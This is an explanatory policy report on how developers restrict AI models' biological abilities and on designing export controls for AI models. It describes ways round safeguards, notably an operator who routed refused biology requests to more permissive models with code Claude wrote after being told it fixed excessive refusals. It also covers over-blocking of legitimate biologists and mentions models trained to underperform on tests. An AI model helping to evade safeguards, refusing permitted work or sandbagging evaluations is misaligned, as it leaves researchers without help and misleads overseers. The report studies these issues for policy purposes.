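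## Can a model's biological abilities be restricted without shutting out science?

Developers can stop a hosted model from explaining known biological weapons with little harm to science, because few researchers need that help. Advanced biology is harder to restrict because a scientist designing a vaccine and a scientist making a virus more dangerous may ask a model the same questions. A filter based only on the questions cannot reliably tell the two apart, so developers have begun to check who is asking. Neither filtering questions nor checking users works on a model that anyone can download.

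### How developers block biology requests

Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and run classifiers to catch requests the models fail to refuse. Anthropic refuses to serve customers in some countries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have trusted access programs, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article in The Irish Times.

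When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it turned on stronger protections against help with biological and other weapons as a precaution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's safeguards at that time were mostly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. The company's tests had shown that the 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer say that with confidence about newer models, so it restricted Fable 5 much more broadly.

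When Fable 5's classifier flags a biology request, a weaker model answers it. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 in that role, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and block, creates training examples from them, and trains the classifier on those examples. To correct mistakes, it rewrites the rules and retrains the classifier.

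The rules are hard to write because useful research can involve dangerous materials. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against helping people study such toxins would also have blocked work on the drug.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

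### What biologists lose

The launch drew a backlash from AI researchers because Anthropic was sending questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a more precise one. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People can now use Fable 5 to interpret a blood test or study for a biology exam, and doctors can get more help with clinical work.

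Professional biologists gained much less, because the classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Later that month the company offered scientists cheaper subscriptions and free credits, but biologists and chemists could still use only its Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

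The 85 percent figure does not show how often the classifier interrupts a working biologist, or how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. No outside group appears to have measured either. OpenAI has not published a rate for its own models, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests what these researchers might be missing. Many medicines work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so an early step in making one is to design a molecule that attaches, called a binder. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 free protein-design software and sent its designs to two outside organizations for testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half the designs worked across 12 target proteins, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. At those rates,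 a laboratory that needs ten working binders would make and test about 20 designs instead of 67 to 100.

Anthropic chose which results to publish, and its announcement doesn't include one for Opus 5 on the same task. If Opus 5 does nearly as well, biologists lose little when the classifier diverts them to it.

### How much models help novices and experts

The best evidence about novices in a real laboratory comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

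Too few people finished the full sequence for the trial to detect a modest benefit, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about 0.7 to 2.6, meaning the models could have reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang and colleagues and also from February 2026, likewise compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, but on computer-based tasks that involved no living material. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. About nine in ten of them reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. Zhang, then at Scale AI, has since joined OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times.

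Neither study covers experts, who worry developers more. In its June 2026 system card, a published report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

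Anthropic evaluated Mythos 5.1 using automated tests, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help, and a planning exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in the company's safety policy.

These results are compatible because the researchers tested different people, tasks and models. A novice with a good written plan can still contaminate a sample or fail to notice a step has gone wrong. A model helps less with those problems than with analyzing data. An expert already has the practical skills, so faster planning and analysis can help them much more. The models also improved between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with the newer ones.

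Even in work done entirely on a computer, the best models are unreliable at the hardest problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a test built from real biological data. Mythos Preview solved 82.6 percent of the 76 questions that at least one human expert had answered, but only 29.6 percent of the 23 that none had. When it solved one of those 23, it usually succeeded in just one or two of five attempts, so a scientist who relied on it would have trouble knowing which answer to trust.

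Researchers cannot settle the question with a more realistic experiment. A hacking test can run from start to finish on a simulated network, but no responsible laboratory would ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. Steph Guerra of the research organization RAND told The Irish Times that, for this reason, "you can't test biology end to end." David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI adds.

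Broad restrictions on experts' work are therefore based mainly on developers' own assessments. Those assessments can justify caution, because a released pathogen could spread far beyond the person who made it. But the restrictions do more harm to research the longer they last, so developers need a way to lift them for people they have reason to trust.

### Why vetting changes the sums

Suppose people have 10 million conversations about biology with a model, and 100 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a filter blocks 95 percent of the malicious conversations and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would block 95 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one in 1,000 blocked conversations would be malicious.

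As with coding requests, harmless conversations far outnumber malicious ones, so a filter that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones would still block about 10,000.

Now suppose the developer vets users first, and those who pass account for 8 million of the conversations. The filter then applies only to the other 2 million. The result depends on how many malicious users pass the vetting.

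| Approach | Malicious conversations stopped | Malicious conversations missed | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter everyone | 95 | 5 | About 100,000 |
| Vet first; 1 malicious conversation comes from a vetted user | About 94 | About 6 | About 20,000 |
| Vet first; 20 malicious conversations come from vetted users | 76 | 24 | About 20,000 |

Compared with the filter alone, good vetting removes four-fifths of the mistaken blocks and lets through about one more malicious conversation. Poor vetting removes just as many mistaken blocks but lets through almost five times as many malicious conversations as the filter alone. In practice, a developer would probably keep a narrower filter for vetted users, to catch requests that no legitimate project needs, and watch for activity that does not fit a user's stated work.

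Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose a system of this kind modeled on banks' checks on their customers. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists, and developers would verify and monitor users. Feldman et al. argue that filters are especially unsuited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein or sequence will do. A filter that recognizes known toxins by name may be unable to recognize a new one.

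### How OpenAI vets researchers

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows how vetting works. A vaccine company, for example, might want its biologists to use OpenAI's main models with fewer blocks. Only organizations can apply, so someone with authority to act for the company must fill in the form. OpenAI requires proof of that person's identity and position, and the proposed research must fit the organization's mission, as vaccine research would in this case.

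The company must also confirm that it has internal controls:

- Staff can report misconduct, for example through an anonymous channel.
- The company takes basic precautions against insiders, such as regularly reviewing who has access and checking backgrounds where appropriate.
- A named person oversees the use of the program and watches for insider threats.

OpenAI can ask for more documents before it approves the application and at any time afterward. If OpenAI approves it, the biologists can use the models for the work described in the application, which may include developing vaccines, analyzing genomes or teaching under supervision. The company must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. OpenAI can suspend the company without a refund.

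Approval does not cover OpenAI's most capable biology models. To use those, the company would have to apply separately for access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model that OpenAI released in April 2026.

The process relies heavily on the applicant's own statements. A false answer breaks the contract, but that would not deter someone already planning a serious crime. The named supervisor and the 24-hour rule are more useful because they make someone inside the organization responsible for noticing problems. They also favor large institutions. A three-person start-up may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats, and a scientist working alone cannot apply at all.

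Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research. Anthropic developed the program with the U.S. government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September. Because Mythos 5.1 was still limited to American organizations, a malaria laboratory in Kenya could not use its biology abilities, even though no export order applied.

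Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the rules that drug companies already follow when they handle dangerous materials, according to The Irish Times. That would save time because those companies have already trained their staff and secured their buildings. But the rules protect physical materials, such as samples in a freezer, and may not cover a scientist who goes home and continues a conversation with the model on a personal account.

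### Five cases of possible misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The cases show how people get around a regional ban and how hard it is to tell what a scientist intends.

In one case, a platform gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists working in countries that Anthropic does not serve. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through the United States and used a service that kept no record of what users typed. Anthropic noticed this in May, when its classifier blocked a grant application for research that would have altered a virus.

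Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic. The operator returned within days, then changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. Claude wrote much of the code for the change, because the operator described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

A stricter filter on one company's model does little if users can switch to another company's. Anthropic shared its findings with the other developers affected, but they would all need similar rules to stop users from avoiding the filter this way.

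In another case, a reseller ran a single account for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The classifier did not block this, partly because the application focused on weakening a virus. When Fable 5's classifier diverts a biology request, Opus 5 answers it, so the user can still get substantial help.

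The classifiers worked better against a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. They limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that most of Claude's help was clerical.

The last two cases concerned toxins. Both researchers described mainly medical goals, such as new painkillers, and both worked in state-supported programs. One asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That could indicate secret weapons work, but a scientist might also be vague to protect a discovery from competitors. Anthropic's investigators could read the conversations at length and still did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

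The scientists might not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A vetting officer who questioned one of them might have been misled by an honest answer.

Asking institutions to vouch for their scientists has the same weakness. It can work well for a university that a rogue researcher would embarrass, but it fails if the institution itself is running the weapons program, so someone else has to judge the institution. Governments have intelligence that could help, which is a good reason to involve them in vetting, but officials can then exclude laboratories for political reasons.

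News coverage can make the safeguards sound more effective than they were. McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked the accounts involved. Anthropic did block them, but in most of the cases Claude had already given some help. In the two toxin cases, the classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

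Anthropic's account met some skepticism, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgments. It had a fair reason, since naming scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. But it also used the cases to argue for trusted access, which it was about to offer.

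The regional ban also applies to ordinary research. In one 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of adversary states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A perfectly enforced ban would have blocked all of them to stop the few that were worrying.

Anthropic concludes that it needs to know who its users are and to keep some record of what they do. Record-keeping is a problem for drug companies, which do not want outsiders to hold their research plans. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The system protects trade secrets, but by default a customer that misuses the model would be reviewing its own conduct.

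### Biological tools that anyone can download

None of these safeguards reach Evo 2 and similar open tools, because people run them on their own machines.

These tools can already design harmless, working viruses. According to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August that 16 genomes designed with Evo models had produced phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The phages killed *E. coli*. Such work could lead to new treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, but a tool that could design working human viruses would be dangerous.

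Developers can try to restrict a model's biological abilities by leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants, but kept phages. The phage project still succeeded, but the exclusion made the model less useful to researchers who study human viruses to make vaccines.

The exclusion can also be reversed. Someone who has the weights can train the model further on the missing sequences, many of which are public. Black and colleagues did this with Evo 2 in 2025 and recovered some of the missing predictive ability. Excluding data is still worth doing for a tool that doesn't need data on human viruses, because the tool loses little and misuse becomes harder, but it cannot be the only protection.

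DNA-synthesis screening applies later, when someone tries to turn a design into a molecule. A company that makes DNA compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate. This works whether the design came from Evo 2, a chatbot or a textbook. Most researchers would hardly notice it, because a university laboratory doesn't have to explain an order for an ordinary gene.

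Screening is not yet mandatory in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, have signed an open letter asking the government to require screening and record-keeping for all synthetic DNA. They want the rule to cover makers of synthesis machines as well as companies that sell DNA. Otherwise, a buyer could avoid screening by buying a machine, though export controls cover some of those machines when they are shipped abroad.

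Like the export lists, screening is weakest against new designs, such as a protein that acts like a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. Screeners would then have to predict what the protein does, which Feldman and colleagues say nobody can reliably do. Checking the customer would still help, because a stranger with no laboratory would have to explain why they wanted the order.

Google DeepMind has tested a different approach called SynthID Bio, which hides a watermark in the proteins that an AI tool designs. A DNA company could use the watermark to tell that a sequence came from a particular tool. But someone using an open model for harm could choose one that doesn't add a watermark.

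### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first in the world. Its tasks are to use AI to speed up work on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and look to give it trusted access to its Gemini and specialized science models.

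Putting both tasks in one place makes sense, because the scientists who use a model to design vaccines will see which safeguards get in their way. They could measure how often a classifier blocks legitimate work, a figure that only the developers have reported so far. A government laboratory may also be able to run sensitive experiments that a company could not run safely or credibly.

The lab is too new to have shown results, and its funding creates a conflict of interest. If the companies pay the full amount, two-thirds of the money will come from developers whose models the lab may have to criticize. It will also depend on those developers for access to their best models. That access can easily stop. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's existing testers.

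## What would a workable control on AI models look like?

A workable control would probably restrict unvetted users' access to a particular dangerous ability of a hosted model until they could get the same ability from an open-weight model. It would be based on a published rule and a test result, and it would lapse unless officials renewed it. Closed weights need separate treatment because a company cannot take back a copy. No American measure so far combines these features. Some critics think no control on models is worth having, and their best evidence comes from the 1990s, when the United States tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners and largely gave up.

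### How the United States controlled encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper might have to try:

Possible keys = 2^(length in bits)

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has so many that nobody could try them all.

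In the early 1990s the State Department listed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. From 1992, companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review, but they generally needed a license for anything stronger. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, used idle computers to break a message encrypted with the export version in about eight days.

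The rules worked badly for published programs. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook that contained encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

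In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain the keys. Anticipating objections, Clinton's order said that exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products. It also said that the government controlled encryption software because of what it did, not because of any information it conveyed.

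Daniel Bernstein was already challenging that second claim. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. He sued in 1995. The next year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997.

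In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with her, two to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline for a final decision and were not subject to court review. But in September the appeals court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Commerce relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

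By then 56-bit keys could be broken too. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. More than 250 members of the House sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. On 14 January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a one-time review. People could post source code online as long as they told the government where it was. The embargo remained on seven countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism.

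Software still supported the weak export versions of encryption after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using export-grade keys from the 1990s and then read the traffic.

### Which causes of the reversal apply to AI

The availability of foreign products was a strong argument against the encryption rules. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. SSLeay, a free library from Australia, gave anyone 128-bit encryption for web traffic. An Australian cipher with a 128-bit key protected a message about as well as an American one, so a buyer who could not get the American product lost almost nothing.

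This cause takes longer to apply to AI models. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption at home, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Foreign open-weight models have recently trailed American ones by some months on hacking, and by longer on the abilities of Mythos Preview. A control can therefore keep a capability from an adversary for a while, which the encryption rules could no longer do by 1999.

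The commercial cost of encryption controls applies more directly to AI. American software companies lost foreign customers to competitors whose governments let them sell strong encryption, and American AI companies could lose customers who fear another sudden cut-off. But a company can sell a restricted AI model without making the buyer less secure, which Netscape could not do with weakened encryption. Using 40-bit encryption made a bank easier to rob, whereas a bank that uses Fable 5 is no less secure when the model refuses to write attack code for a stranger. A security team is closer to the position of Netscape's customers, because it may lose help it needs.

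The Bernstein case helps open-weight developers more than it helps Anthropic, because Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, while Anthropic was selling a service and had no plan to publish. But the appeals panel limited its ruling to source code, which programmers read. Researchers study weights, but nobody reads them that way. The panel's objections to the licensing procedure apply much better to the June 2026 order, since Commerce set no end date for it and promised no hearing or appeal if it reimposed the requirement. A court might object to the same features in a control on a model's answers if it accepted that those answers are speech.

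### The case against controlling models at all

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue against trying to limit who has powerful models. They say that the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling, so a government would need increasingly intrusive controls to keep the ability scarce. They also think scarcity is dangerous, because it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society unprepared if one of their models leaks.

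They would put most of the protection where attacks cause harm. A request to a model for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email service can check the sender and scan the links. The reasoning behind DNA-synthesis screening is similar.

The argument is strong against a permanent control and against any control on a model that people can already download. It is weaker against a short restriction on a hosted model, because the restriction can give defenders time to fix their software. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is also harder to apply in biology, where defenders may have to develop and manufacture a vaccine.

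Another objection, from Reddie, is that officials who regulate how people use a model must depend on companies to watch customers and judge their intentions, although the companies' commercial interests may conflict with the public's. This is a serious drawback, but leaving models uncontrolled would not avoid it, because developers already decide which requests to refuse.

### China's draft controls

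China's draft export controls on its own AI models do not cover the hosted access that the June 2026 order cut off. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three involve AI. Of these, six would be banned from export and 17 would require an export license, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

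A developer would need a license to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to National Law Review (2026):

- Its compute is at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on specified public evaluations at the time of export.

Core technology includes weights, important saved versions from training and source code.

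The compute test would currently cover no models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models meet the parameter test: Kimi K3 and three from Baidu and Alibaba.

The two tests give different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters on each token. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 3 × 10^13 tokens, the usual estimate would be:

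6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

The model would be far below the compute threshold but above the parameter threshold. However, developers choose how many parameters to use, so a company could stay under the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion. That might hold back Alibaba, which said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

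The ranking test stays current because older models drop out as better ones appear. But the draft does not say who would rank the models, and ChinaTalk notes that rankings often disagree. A model could qualify based on overall performance, a specialized skill, safety, training efficiency or usage, so a cheap, popular model could need a license even if it had no dangerous abilities.

Under separate entries based on training data, China would ban exports of models trained on what it calls "core data" and used to provide services, and would restrict those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exclusion for models whose training data are no more than 0.1 percent important data, if the developer also meets several safety conditions. A developer would have to know a great deal about its training data to use this exclusion.

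For restricted models, China's commerce ministry looks at whether technology leaves the country, according to its answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A developer would not need a license to let a Brazilian company use such a model through an app or programming interface, but would need one to install the model on the company's servers. If the developer put the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil, it might get a license automatically.

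This avoids the legal dispute over hosted access, but a criminal in Brazil could still use a restricted model's hacking abilities without holding the weights. The draft bans exports of certain technology for generating malicious code, but its entries on large models protect Chinese companies' know-how better than they prevent misuse. ChinaTalk also reads those entries as mainly about intellectual property.

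Technology that is already public would be exempt. National Law Review notes that the exemption does not cover the first release of a new model, though the ministry promises automatic licenses for open releases. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian businesses running Chinese models on their own machines could face uncertainty about future versions.

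The biopharmaceutical entries distinguish more sharply between owning a technology and using it. A Chinese company could not transfer ownership of its proprietary platform for cell and gene therapy, or for siRNA drugs, which use short pieces of RNA to switch off genes. But it could license the platform to a foreign company, use it for contract work for foreign customers, or export the technology needed to make a particular drug. It would need a license to export its methods for finding entirely new drug targets. The draft bans exports of specified methods for modifying pathogens, with no exception for products.

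This design lets patients abroad get medicines while the underlying platform stays Chinese. It could still be hard to apply, because the announcement does not explain whether an exclusive, permanent license counts as a sale. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) interprets the October measures, including those on biotechnology, as an attempt to gain new leverage over other countries. The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

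One part of the announcement, in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register with the ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including under deals already in progress. The duty applies when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. The exporter reports the recipient, destination, planned use and expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

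Registration does not require the ministry's approval. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's report that two leading developers registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing within a week. That suggests the process can be quick for large companies, but the account comes from the government's side.

The rest was still a draft in early December. Comments closed on 15 November, and Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state newspaper commentary, confirmed that the consultation had ended. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note of 1 December, said the final scope was undecided. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed.

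### What to control

Anyone designing a control has to choose what it covers, what triggers it, whom it restricts, what procedure it follows, and how it ends. The table shows these choices for the main U.S. measures.

| Measure | What it covers | Trigger | Who is restricted | Procedure | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (weights) | Closed weights | 10^26 training operations | Companies based outside the listed places | Public rule | No end date; BIS repealed it |
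| June 2026 order | Two models, including hosted access | A reported jailbreak | Every foreign person | Private letter | Commerce's discretion |
| GPT-5.6 request | Release of one model family | A planned release | Everyone except chosen partners | Request | Officials' approval |
| White House review | Release of covered models | Classified hacking test | Trusted partners and the public | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days before partners get access |
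| Section 744.24 | Chips in foreign data centers | More than 12 million TPP | Companies tied to China, Macau or embargoed countries | Public rule | No end date |
| ECCN 3A069 | Laboratory instruments | Technical specifications | Buyers in most countries, above all China | Public rule | No end date |

Model weights are the natural thing to control when the main fear is permanently losing control of a model. Export law suits weights because a file leaves the country at a definite moment. But a control on weights doesn't stop someone from misusing the model through an app, and it has little effect once a comparable open model exists.

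If officials restrict hosted access instead, they can stop a remote user at once and restore access later. But they also stop the user's harmless work, as happened to everyone who used Fable 5 for ordinary tasks.

Chips are easier to count than files, and a country that cannot get enough of them will struggle to train or run the best models. Chip controls are therefore useful against a government's long-term program, but they are a poor response to a dangerous ability newly discovered in a model that is already on sale.

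Restricting one ability of a model interferes least with its other uses. A provider can block requests to write code for cyberattacks and still let a novelist use the model. This works only on a hosted model with good safeguards.

Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organization, develop this option in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). They propose giving defenders a lead through "differential access", under which a developer promotes wide use of low-risk cyber abilities, manages access to riskier ones, and denies the riskiest by default. Defenders would get priority even at the strictest level. The June order did the opposite by cutting off foreign defenders' access to Mythos 5, but the list of trusted partners two weeks later came closer to the proposal.

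Large companies are also easier to put on a list than the small hospitals and software projects that may need help most. Indirect access through a product such as Claude Security partly solves this problem.

### What should trigger the control

A developer can know before training begins whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, and officials can check this without running the model. But over time, a threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models would also cover many ordinary ones. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

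Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, which is manageable for a regulator. But a model could stop being covered because someone else trained a bigger one, even if its dangerous abilities were still unavailable elsewhere.

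In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead, with rules for companies that meet a trigger such as a large annual budget for AI research. This suits duties that apply to a whole company, like secure storage and incident reporting. It works less well as an export trigger because a rich company has many harmless models, while a small laboratory could build a dangerous biological design tool.

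Test results come closest to measuring the danger. They can still mislead if testers give the model too little help or time, or if a developer trains it to do badly. In biology, nobody can safely run the most realistic test. Testers also need to compare the results with those of open models.

A sensible trigger would therefore require that the model can do the dangerous task and that no freely available model can. In July, leading American models could turn some known browser flaws into full control of the target and Kimi K3 could not, so a control on that ability would have met both conditions. The tasks in Amazon's report would not have met the second condition if Anthropic was right that Kimi K2.7 could do them.

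Incidents can reveal problems that tests miss, but basing a long restriction on them is risky because, as Reddie notes, no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak. Officials need a way to grade incidents. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scoring system modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws. A high score could justify restricting the affected ability for a few days while independent testers check it. Companies should not control the scores alone, because they benefit from low ones.

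### Whom to restrict

Nationality suits the deemed-export rule and little else. It excludes a trusted engineer from Canada and admits an American criminal.

Country-based limits are simpler because a provider can refuse accounts and connections from an embargoed place. They make sense when a foreign government is the threat. But users can route traffic through another country or buy access from a reseller, as some scientists did with Claude.

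A list of named entities puts the burden on organizations that officials have reason to suspect. If officials list a Chinese military institute, every company knows to refuse it, while an ordinary hospital in the same city can remain a customer. But the list is limited by what the government knows, so a front company registered last week will not be on it.

Vetting is a better way to control access to the most dangerous abilities because users have to show a legitimate need. Feldman and colleagues' proposal for biology, under which institutions vouch for their scientists, could extend to hacking. A provider might ask only for an email address for ordinary use, but require proof of employment before a security worker can generate working attacks. Independent researchers who find important flaws have no employer to provide that proof, so a workable scheme would need another route for them,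 such as a reference from a software company that has accepted their earlier reports.

If each country vets customers separately, a company with offices in Paris and Chicago may have to be vetted twice. Allies could agree on common standards and accept each other's decisions. They could also agree on which model abilities to restrict, so that a customer refused by an American provider could not buy the same abilities from a French one.

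The encryption dispute shows how hard it is to get countries to apply the same controls. In December 1998 Washington persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to cover mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Each member could still decide how to apply the controls, and the United States relaxed its own rules 13 months later. A smaller group of countries with frontier developers or major data centers could move faster, but it would have to give partners access in return for their cooperation. The June order and September's request to keep new models from British testers make that offer less credible.

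*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares advanced AI with weapons of mass destruction. It argues that even rival powers share an interest in keeping it from terrorists, by securing chips and model weights and building safeguards into models. A shared interest is plausible for a narrow ability such as help with a biological weapon, but less so for hacking, since governments also hack each other. China's draft offers easier exports to members of its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so the United States and China may end up building competing groups.

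### By what procedure

A public rule treats competitors alike and lets outsiders point out mistakes. BIS could use one to define dangerous abilities and explain how companies apply for access. But if BIS had to write the rule after discovering a serious flaw, attackers might use the flaw for months before the rule was finished.

Letters solve that problem, but they bring secrecy and unequal treatment. Spencer Fane notes that customers had no say when Commerce imposed and lifted the June controls, and that other developers still have no common standard to follow. Requests are even faster, but they are the hardest for an excluded customer to challenge.

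China's interim registration suggests that an early step can also help officials learn who is exporting what before they decide which exports need a license. But companies must judge for themselves whether an unfinished rule covers them. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that it is still unsettled which activities exporters must register. U.S. officials could similarly ask developers to report transfers of closed frontier weights without requiring permission for each one.

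Congress could also set up a licensing system. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that did not. Such a law would avoid the argument over whether a chatbot answer is an export. It could also cover domestic users, who pose some of the same risks.

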